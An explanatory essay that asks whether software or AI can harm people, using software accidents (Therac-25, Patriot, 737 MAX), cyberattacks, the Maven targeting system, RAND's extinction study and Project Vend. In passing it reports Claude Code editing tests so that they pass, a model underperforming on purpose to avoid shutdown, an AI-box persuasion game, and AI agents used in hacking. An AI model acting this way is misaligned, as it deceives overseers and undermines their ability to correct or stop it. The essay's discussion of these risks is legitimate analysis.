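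Hands seem necessary because people do most things to the physical world with them, and a home computer can do little by itself beyond lighting up a screen and printing pages. An AI agent's equivalent of hands is whatever tools and helpers it can use, and its operators can add tools in an afternoon without changing the model.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offered a thought experiment in the 2026 debate. If 10,000 naked humans were put on the savannah, they would eventually develop nuclear weapons. Soares meant that people are dangerous because of their minds, and that nobody had to give them guns first. But the example relies on those humans having hands. Chimpanzees are a better example because they have hands too, and according to *Stuxnet, not Skynet* humans have killed about 80% of them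 in a century, largely by destroying their habitat, poaching them and spreading disease. Hands evidently didn't make the difference between the two species, though this doesn't show that a mind could manage without any hands, including other people's.

A reader who commented on that post gave what I would otherwise call the sceptic's best reply.

In the post's story, the AI needs robot factories, armed drones and a laboratory that can make viruses. The reader argued that if people keep control of those, the AI never gets as far as killing anyone. This is a reasonable plan, but it makes safety depend on how well people guard the machines, and the claim that software is harmless was supposed to hold even if nobody guarded them. The reader also acknowledged that one could argue an AI would be persuasive enough to get past the guards.

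### A tool with no aims

People don't think of a calculator as wanting anything, and Schmidt took the same view of today's AI at the 2026 debate: "It doesn't say what it wants. We say what it wants." Wellman had made a similar point in 2018 about a video of robots opening a door, saying that somebody had made the robots want to go into the next room and that they had not decided to go themselves.

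This is reassuring only if people correctly specify what they want. Wellman imagined a self-driving car that runs over a cyclist and explains that swerving would have woken the passenger. The car harms the cyclist without having any aims of its own. Tegmark added that a heat-seeking missile is dangerous even though it has no emotions.

A home computer mostly carries out one command at a time, and a payment system follows rules that the bank's programmers wrote. An AI agent gets a goal and chooses the steps itself. Rush doubted that size alone would ever make a model pursue goals, remember things or take actions, and thought that engineers would have to build other software around it. Companies do build AI agents roughly this way. One panellist said that when Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was asked for a program that passes certain tests, it sometimes edited the tests to make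 them easier. Schmidt replied that the agent would do all the steps if told to, and Soares answered that this was only sometimes true.

The tool view is common among people who work on AI, and those who hold it tend to trust the off switch. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. One statement was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

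Only 35% agreed with that statement, so the switch-off claim is not widely accepted among experts. The average rating was 2.9 among academics, 2.7 in industry and 1.3 among the safety researchers, of whom there were about ten at most. Slightly more, 37%, agreed that future AIs would be tools without their own goals or drives, while 51% expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

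The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe it could be switched off, to think that others overstated catastrophic risks, and to want more capable AI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have a drive towards self-preservation and to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

The clusters also differed in what people had read. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as staying in operation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

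Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. That may be partly true, but the survey can't establish it, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety. The links were also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Reading a short passage about AI hardly changed respondents' opinions. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

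### Things that sound like films

When people call an idea about AI absurd, they may mean only that it is unfamiliar. Ruchir Puri, then chief architect of IBM's Watson, told the 2018 debate that a computer needed about 750 pictures of cats to recognise a cat, while his small daughters had needed one. He thought the machines under discussion were so far off that asking whether to fear them was almost humorous. At the 2026 debate, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch described systems that discuss images and work as competent research assistants. Puri's joke was fair about the software of 2018, but it was a poor guide to what software could do eight years later.

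People who worry about AI tend to make the opposite mistake. People often judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and films have given us pictures of killer robots. When Greiner's company asked women in a focus group about a robot vacuum cleaner, they imagined the Terminator pushing a vacuum and didn't want it in the house. Some owners later thought their Roombas were cunning. One was sure that a Roomba had moved a pot to get past a barrier and escape, but Greiner thought it had moved the pot by accident.

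Writers on AI risk can make this mistake too. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that humanity's defeat would be boring, then imagines robot butlers stabbing their owners and household 3-D printers making attack drones. Details like these make a story more gripping but less probable, because more things have to be true. One reader defended such sketches as explorations of what is possible rather than forecasts, which is a good defence as long as nobody treats them as forecasts.

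Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, two of Field's respondents each named one of these two mistakes. One named the belief that people can turn off AIs that behave badly, and the other named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Film-makers choose plots because they are exciting, so a scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

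### Tyson and the box

Tyson's view has changed a lot. In 2018, he agreed that software without physical means is just a box. He also said his deepest doubt about the futures in films was that nobody understood consciousness, so nobody could assume that a clever enough computer would have it. Wellman and Tegmark replied that a machine need not be conscious to be a problem. According to InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt*, Tyson accepted in a keynote at the Rev 4 conference that AI needed some checks, but dismissed the idea of mechanised overlords dominating the world.

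He closed the 2026 debate very differently. He still expected people to absorb most AI into their lives, as they had absorbed satellite navigation. But about AI that surpasses all human intelligence, he said, "I have to agree with Nate" (Soares). He called that branch of AI "lethal" and said, "No one should build it." He wanted every country to agree by treaty not to build it, and compared this with the Cold War, when the two sides negotiated because they knew a nuclear exchange would kill everyone.

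Tyson did not say what had changed his mind. He had spent the evening listening to Soares, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had discussed on Tyson's own programme, StarTalk, how a model might deliberately underperform to avoid being unplugged. Tyson did not mention unplugging AI in his closing remarks. But someone who was sure he could unplug a superintelligence would have little need for a treaty against building one, so Tyson had presumably stopped relying on the switch-off claim, at least for that kind of AI.

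## Has software already killed people?

Engineers began connecting computers to radiation machines, missile batteries and aircraft long before Tyson talked about a box without physical means. Investigators have linked hundreds of deaths to software. None of the programs involved was an AI agent, but the deaths are enough to refute the claim, as stated, that software is harmless.

### The Therac-25

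The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals and clinics had eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons went straight into the patient, and magnets spread the beam to make it safe. For deeper ones, the machine turned the beam into X-rays, which took about 100 times the current. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path, so the main danger was firing the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position. Such machines traditionally had interlocks, physical devices that keep the beam off unless everything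 is in place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator was about to give a man 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) in the upper back. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not read the entry again. Another part, running at the same time, read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The program apparently never compared the two settings. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

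The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as operators routinely did. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to fetch help when the beam hit him again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times what his doctors had prescribed. He died of complications five months later.

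Three weeks after that accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died on 1 May. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then found that the fault appeared only if someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced typist does. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the edit had to be quick.

The third death, in Yakima, Washington, involved a different error. During set-up, the program added one to a counter on each pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could only count to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator pressed "set" at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications related to the overdose. Because he already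 had terminal cancer, the two deaths in Tyler are clearer evidence that software has killed people.

AECL had been extremely confident that nothing like this could happen, based on a 1983 safety analysis. Leveson and Turner report that the analysis left out programming errors, the kind of error that caused the accidents, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the number. People were surer of the machine than of the evidence against it. When the first injured patient said that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible.

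### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which fires missiles to intercept other missiles, was defending the air base there but never fired at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

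The computer counted the time since it had last started in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would be next, it had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tenth that it counted. After 100 hours, the error had grown to about a third of a second:

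100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO put the resulting tracking error, the distance a Scud travels in that time, at 687 metres, which assumes a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO also gives for a Scud, the error would be about 575 metres. Either error is far too large, because once the radar has spotted an object, the computer works out a small region of sky where the object should appear next and ignores everything outside it. A Scud would already have been outside that region after about 20 hours, when the error was 137 metres.

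The Army had received Israeli data on 11 February showing that the region shifted by 20% after eight hours, and it released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

This is weaker evidence than the Therac-25 against the claim that software is harmless, because the Scud killed the victims and the Patriot might have missed it even if it had fired. It does show that a tiny arithmetic error can remove a protection that people's lives depend on.

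### One faulty sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes what happened when that reading was wrong.

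In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

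The next day, the same aircraft took off with a new crew as Lion Air flight 610. The two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees, according to the Aviation Safety Network. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings after take-off from Addis Ababa. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the sensor's vane off. This time the pilots cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. MCAS's next command had no effect, as the timeline from the French air accident investigators, the BEA, confirms. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power to use the electric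 controls, The Independent reported, and MCAS forced the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

MCAS responded to the reading much as Boeing had intended, but the reading was false. The programmers had not made a slip like the ones in the Therac-25. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argued that almost all accidents involving software come from flaws in what engineers asked it to do, rather than from errors in the code. The flaw in MCAS was in every 737 MAX, whereas a worn part usually affects one aircraft.

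### Damage on purpose

Criminals and governments have also used code to cause damage deliberately. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant by changing the speed of its centrifuges, which spin uranium as a gas to enrich it, until some broke. The operators' screens showed normal readings during the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, possibly because of Stuxnet. Nobody is known to have died, but the case shows that code can wreck heavy machinery.

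On 23 December 2015, attackers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and used them to disconnect substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, and nobody is known to have died. Longer power cuts can kill people who depend on heating or medical equipment at home, so the manual controls probably mattered a great deal.

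A cyberattack in London may have contributed to a patient's death. On 3 June 2024, attackers hit Synnovis, a company that tests blood and other samples for hospitals, with ransomware, malicious software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. The attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). Hospitals could not match patients' blood, so they gave everyone type O, which almost anyone can receive. Sky News' *Patient's death linked to cyber attack on NHS, hospital trust says* reported that this contributed to a national shortage of type O.

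A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack, according to Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025). The patient might have died anyway, so software's role is much less certain than in the Tyler deaths. The malware was never connected to any machine that could hurt the patient, but the delay it caused was still one of the contributing factors.

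### Four routes from code to injury

These cases suggest four routes by which software can injure people, and some of the cases involve more than one.

- Faulty control of a machine: the software sends a harmful command to powerful equipment by mistake, as with the Therac-25's beam and the 737 MAX's stabiliser.
- Hostile control of a machine: somebody uses software to make equipment do damage, as in Iran and Ukraine. More recent attackers have used AI agents.
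- False information: people act on something untrue, or fail to act because of it. The Therac-25's display showed an underdose, so the operator gave the patient a second overdose. Dangerous advice from a chatbot would also belong here.
- Loss of a service: something that keeps people alive stops working, such as a laboratory, an electricity supply or a missile defence.

The objection that software has no arms applies mainly to the first two routes, because software must be connected to a machine to control it. False information can cause harm if someone reads it on a screen and believes it. A service can fail when its computers stop, so control of an office network can be enough for an attacker. Even if language models only talk, as Smith says, they could still harm people at least through false information.

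### "The machine did it"

Someone who believes software is harmless can reply that it did not kill any of these people. Radiation killed the patients in Tyler, a Scud killed the soldiers, and the passengers died when their aircraft hit the ground or the sea. People also built the machines, ignored warnings and pressed the buttons.

All of this is true, but most human killing at a distance works the same way. An artillery crew never touches the people it kills. Someone who mails a poisoned cake relies on a postal worker to deliver it and on the victim to eat it, but no court would acquit the poisoner on the grounds that the poison caused the death.

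The reply is better as a point about blame, since the Therac-25's program had no intentions and it would be silly to hold it responsible. Leveson and Turner consider it almost useless to attribute such accidents to software error, because software was only one contributing factor and fixing one bug leaves others. They also blame AECL's engineering and its slow response to reports of injuries. However, the claim that software is harmless is about what software can cause, and a program can help cause a death even when all the blame belongs to people.

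The reply is also right that software needs something connected to it to cause physical harm. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same programming error that killed the two patients in Tyler, but its independent protective circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the error was only a nuisance. Fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the error.

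The deaths required both the software error and hardware without adequate interlocks. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and with a program that read the corrected entry, it would have treated the next two safely as well. Leveson concluded that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on where people use it.

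Software cannot kill anyone if it controls nothing dangerous, nobody acts on its output and nobody's life depends on it. But a system is not harmless merely because it is software, so someone would have to check what it is connected to and who relies on it.

### Would switching it off have helped?

These cases also test the switch-off claim, though only on software that is far less capable than people.

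| Case | What switching off could have done |
|---|---|
| Therac-25 in Tyler | Nothing about the first dose, but it could have prevented the second and saved the next patient |
| Patriot battery | Restarting it every few hours would have corrected the clock; leaving it off would have left the base undefended |
| Lion Air 737 MAX | Cutting the power to the stabiliser worked on one flight, but the next crew did not know this |
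| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX | Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the pilots unable to correct the stabiliser |
| Stuxnet | Stopping the centrifuges could have saved many of them, if the operators had known |
| Ukraine's power grid | Nothing once the power was off, because people needed it back on |
| Synnovis | Little once the laboratory's systems had failed, because the harm came from losing them |

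The Patriot failure is the best example in favor of the off switch. A restart took only 60 to 90 seconds, and GAO found that restarting every few hours would have eliminated the error. But nobody had told the crew how long the system could safely run between restarts. US commanders had also refused to attach data recorders, which might have revealed the problem, because they feared the recorders could cause an unexpected shutdown.

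The Therac-25's automatic shut-off worked, but it took about 0.3 seconds to stop the beam. No operator could have reacted faster. Even afterwards, the operator in Tyler could not see or hear the first patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Her only evidence was a display that showed too small a dose.

Apart from the malware, none of these programs did anything to stay running. People had trouble stopping them in time because the harm happened quickly, they had wrong information or they needed the service. The centre in Tyler took its Therac-25 out of use the day after its first accident, tested it, found nothing wrong and put it back into use on 7 April 1986. The second patient received his fatal overdose four days later. US regulators did not ask AECL to tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment until February 1987, 20 months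 after the first Therac-25 overdose.

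## What can AI systems reach through the internet and connected machines?

The programs behind the Therac-25 and 737 MAX accidents were built into the machines they controlled. An AI agent usually starts out separate from such machines, so the software that carries out its commands needs a network connection to the equipment and an account with permission to operate it.

### Watering the tomatoes

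Suppose someone going on holiday wants an AI agent to look after a bed of tomatoes. A moisture sensor in the soil and an electric valve on the hose are both connected to the home wifi. The owner types "Water the tomatoes when the soil gets dry".

The software around the model sends it this request, along with descriptions of two tools, one that reads the sensor and one that opens the valve for a chosen number of minutes. The model writes a command to read the sensor. The software runs the command and gives the model the result, 12% moisture, as more text. The model then writes something like `open_valve(minutes=10)`, but the valve has not opened yet.

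The software recognises this line as a command and sends a message over the internet to the company that makes the valve. The message includes an access token, a long secret code that works like a password. The owner supplied it when setting up the agent. The company's server checks that the token matches the owner's account and forwards the instruction to the valve. A small circuit in the valve switches on a current, an electromagnet lifts a plunger, and water runs onto the tomatoes. Ten minutes later the current stops. The sensor now reads 35%, and the model sends the owner a message saying that the tomatoes have been watered.

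The soil would have stayed dry without the model's text, even though the model never touched the hose. The owner could have prevented the watering by leaving out the valve tool, cancelling the token or turning off the tap. The manufacturer could also build the valve so that it never stays open for more than 15 minutes, whatever message arrives. This is probably the best protection against a model error, because it still works if the model writes 1,000 instead of 10. The independent circuits on the Therac-20 protected patients in much the same way.

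In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a similar answer to the objections that AI is only software and has no body. They argue that we learn little about what AI can do by calling it software, and that a robot body is only one way to affect the world. As evidence, they cite two early research systems, ReAct, which combined written reasoning with actions, and Toolformer, which learned to call other programs and use the results. They add that these experiments do not show that AI can reliably run critical infrastructure. That is fair, although agents have improved greatly since then.

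Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish what a system is permitted to do from what it is technically able to do. If the valve company issues one token for all its products, the tomato agent may also be able to open the garage door, though nobody intended that. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies in four other countries caution organisations against giving agents overly broad access to systems, data and tools, and note that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

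Plenty of dangerous equipment has no internet connection, and a model cannot open a valve that only turns by hand. This limits what AI systems can reach, but software can sometimes get into offline equipment. Stuxnet, for example, reached a plant that its operators had kept off the internet.

### Access that nobody granted

AI agents can also break into computer systems, and attackers started using them for this much more often in autumn 2026. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used ready-made software that connects a model to hacking tools, which security professionals had designed to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

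The NCSC found that these agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But it said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents were easy to detect because they were noisy, though later ones may be stealthier. Standard security practices would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

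This counts against the idea that AI is an exceptionally brilliant hacker. But an attacker can still do damage with known methods if it can try them on a great many systems quickly. The NCSC gave the example of a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which an agent can find in minutes.

The NCSC soon sounded more alarmed. In November, its *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. In December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in the most advanced models changes the risks for every organisation.

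On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns around the world, since at least October, against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an order from the Trump administration tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI means today's AI, not the hypothetical kind in the extinction argument. The announcement describes attackers breaking into computer systems and stealing data, and mentions no damaged equipment or injuries.

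The FBI did not name any victims or culprits. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools on federal, state and local bodies and on infrastructure organisations. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). (Criminals are not the only source of such attacks, since the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July was OpenAI's own.)

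There is good evidence that AI agents can help attackers break into networks. Getting from an office network to the controls of a turbine is a further step, and neither agency reported an agent doing this. But attackers may not need to reach such controls to harm people, as the Synnovis attack showed.

Defenders have some good options. The FBI recommends that organisations set their systems to cut off intruders automatically, because a person may be too slow. It also recommends replacing permanent passwords for software with short-lived ones that permit only specific tasks, and requiring a person's approval before an AI tool that reads outside messages can make payments or change records. AI also helps defenders find weaknesses. In Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that the project behind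 Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Armed forces can connect AI to their own systems, while criminals have to break into most of the systems they want to use. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US military relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify important targets and help choose weapons in the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven, made by the company Palantir, combines data from many sources. The Decoder reported that it also contained Anthropic's language model, Claude, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign.

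That day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the strike and that it killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including 182 from Iranian state media, as KEYT reported. President Trump said "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although US officials had told reporters otherwise.

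The main dispute is over what the AI contributed. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, sources who took part in the military's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that Maven then recommended it for attack. They also said that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars now took minutes, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

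Other accounts focus more on failures that began long before the war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note never reached the people who needed it because their computer systems did not share information. A New York Times report, published in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, said investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude does not directly create targets. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. By late October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

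If Bloomberg's account is right, Maven passed on a mistake that was already in the records. A human planner reading the same records might have made the same mistake, so the children might have died without any AI. The software probably did change the pace, and the number of targets that staff had to check. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a slower process would have caught the error, and the unpublished findings may not settle it either.

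Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike. That supports the view that humans still decide, but it doesn't make the software harmless, because false information can also contribute to deaths, as it did in Tyler.

Maven has also performed poorly at some tasks. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old, and the reported error in Minab came from records, not from the system misreading an image. The figures are evidence that military AI was less capable than people often imagine, but not that it was safe, since a weapon aimed at a wrongly identified object can still kill whoever is there.

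### "It could do harm, but it couldn't kill everyone"

By the UN's count, the Minab strike killed about one in every 50 million people alive. A sceptic can therefore accept everything above and still argue only that AI may help to kill many people but could not kill everyone. Because humans are hard to wipe out, this is a much better argument than saying that software cannot hurt anyone.

For *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to humanity's survival. The team looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

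Nuclear war appears unlikely to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout, and subsequent cold and hunger, because humans are so numerous and widespread. Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable. An AI could in principle make the whole planet too hot for humans by having factories produce gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, but it would need to produce them on a huge scale while evading international monitoring.

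Vermeer regarded pandemics as a more serious threat, though still a very difficult way to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 survivors. An AI trying to cause extinction would then have to find them, many in remote places or in hiding.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
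- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

RAND found that it would be immensely challenging for an AI to cause human extinction, but that nobody could rule it out. The study did not estimate the probability. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considers extinction highly unlikely but not impossible, and thinks stronger safety measures make more sense than shutting down AI research. The Sociable's account of the study, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), noted that AI could still cause considerable devastation without killing everyone.

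Needing four things at once makes extinction less likely, but perhaps by less than it seems. A system that was very good at deceiving people could use that skill to gain control of factories, so someone who expects an AI to be skilled at deception should also think it more likely to control factories. The last requirement is the hardest to picture with present technology, because people provide the electricity, spare parts and repairs that data centres need.

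I would question the first requirement more than RAND does.

An AI like Bostrom's paperclip maker could cause human extinction without aiming for it, because people would die as a side effect. But it would need even more control over the physical world than an AI that set out to kill.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied that RAND had overstated how hard the task would be. It argued that an AI in control of society could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides, and could take its time because humanity would probably never regain control. This weakens the argument about scattered survivors, since an AI with unlimited time could keep looking for them. But the reply assumes that the AI has already taken control, while the switch-off claim is about whether people could stop it before then.

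Sienicki and Sienicki reach a conclusion close to RAND's by a different argument. They divide the path to extinction into steps: an AI system contributes to a dangerous process, the process has real effects, the effects spread widely, people fail to stop them, a catastrophe for the whole of civilisation follows, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own evidence. The cyberattacks of 2026 are good evidence for the first two steps, but there is no comparable evidence for the last.

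They also warn against treating extinction as the only terrible outcome. Civilisation could collapse for good while some people survived, or humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future while remaining fairly comfortable. Showing that some people would survive doesn't rule out either outcome. The paper is a framework, with no experiments or estimate of how likely any of this is, so it is mainly useful for showing what evidence is missing.

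### Novices in a laboratory

Some evidence exists on how much AI helps people with biology, which bears on RAND's concern about pandemics. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI models, and both groups could use the internet.

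AI help made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About 5% of the group with AI did, compared with about 7% of the group without it. This supports the sceptics' view that a chatbot's instructions can't replace practical experience. It is stronger evidence than a written test because the participants had to do the tasks.

However, those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences too. The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. The participants were also novices, so the results don't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may lack only a plan.

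### Damage that continues without the AI

Both the RAND study and the reply to it describe an AI that works towards extinction over a long period, which would give people many chances to interrupt it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI need not stay active while a disaster unfolds. In a fragile enough system, one action could start a chain of failures that continues by itself, much as a power cut can spread from one region to the next. Switching off the AI after that first action would not stop the damage. They add that anyone who proposes such a chain must specify the first action, how the damage would spread and which safeguards would have to fail.

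## Can AI systems pay or persuade people to act for them?

RAND listed the ability to persuade people to help among the things an AI would need to cause human extinction. A system with willing helpers has little need for a body, since a person can sign for a parcel, unlock a door or turn a valve that has no internet connection. The claim that software can't physically harm people therefore depends partly on people refusing its dangerous requests.

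A program could get people to help it in four ways. It could pay someone, who may not care what the work is for. It could persuade someone that the work is worth doing, or deceive them about what the work is. Someone could also become so attached to the program that they act for its sake. Real cases often combine these. For example, a paid worker may also misunderstand the job.

Much of the worry goes back to 2002, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, played an AI locked in a box and twice persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. He never published the conversations, so nobody can check what worked or whether it would work on a guard with something real to lose. Two games between humans are also weak evidence about software. Better evidence now comes from companies that have given AI agents money to spend and from researchers who have measured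 how conversations with AI affect thousands of people.

### A shop in the lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which the company let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, message customers and write emails. Claudius was told that it was a digital agent and that people from the company Andon Labs would restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee, so it paid for physical work from the start. The experiment was partly staged, since Andon Labs also played the wholesaler and the emails reached no one else.

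Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also told customers it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

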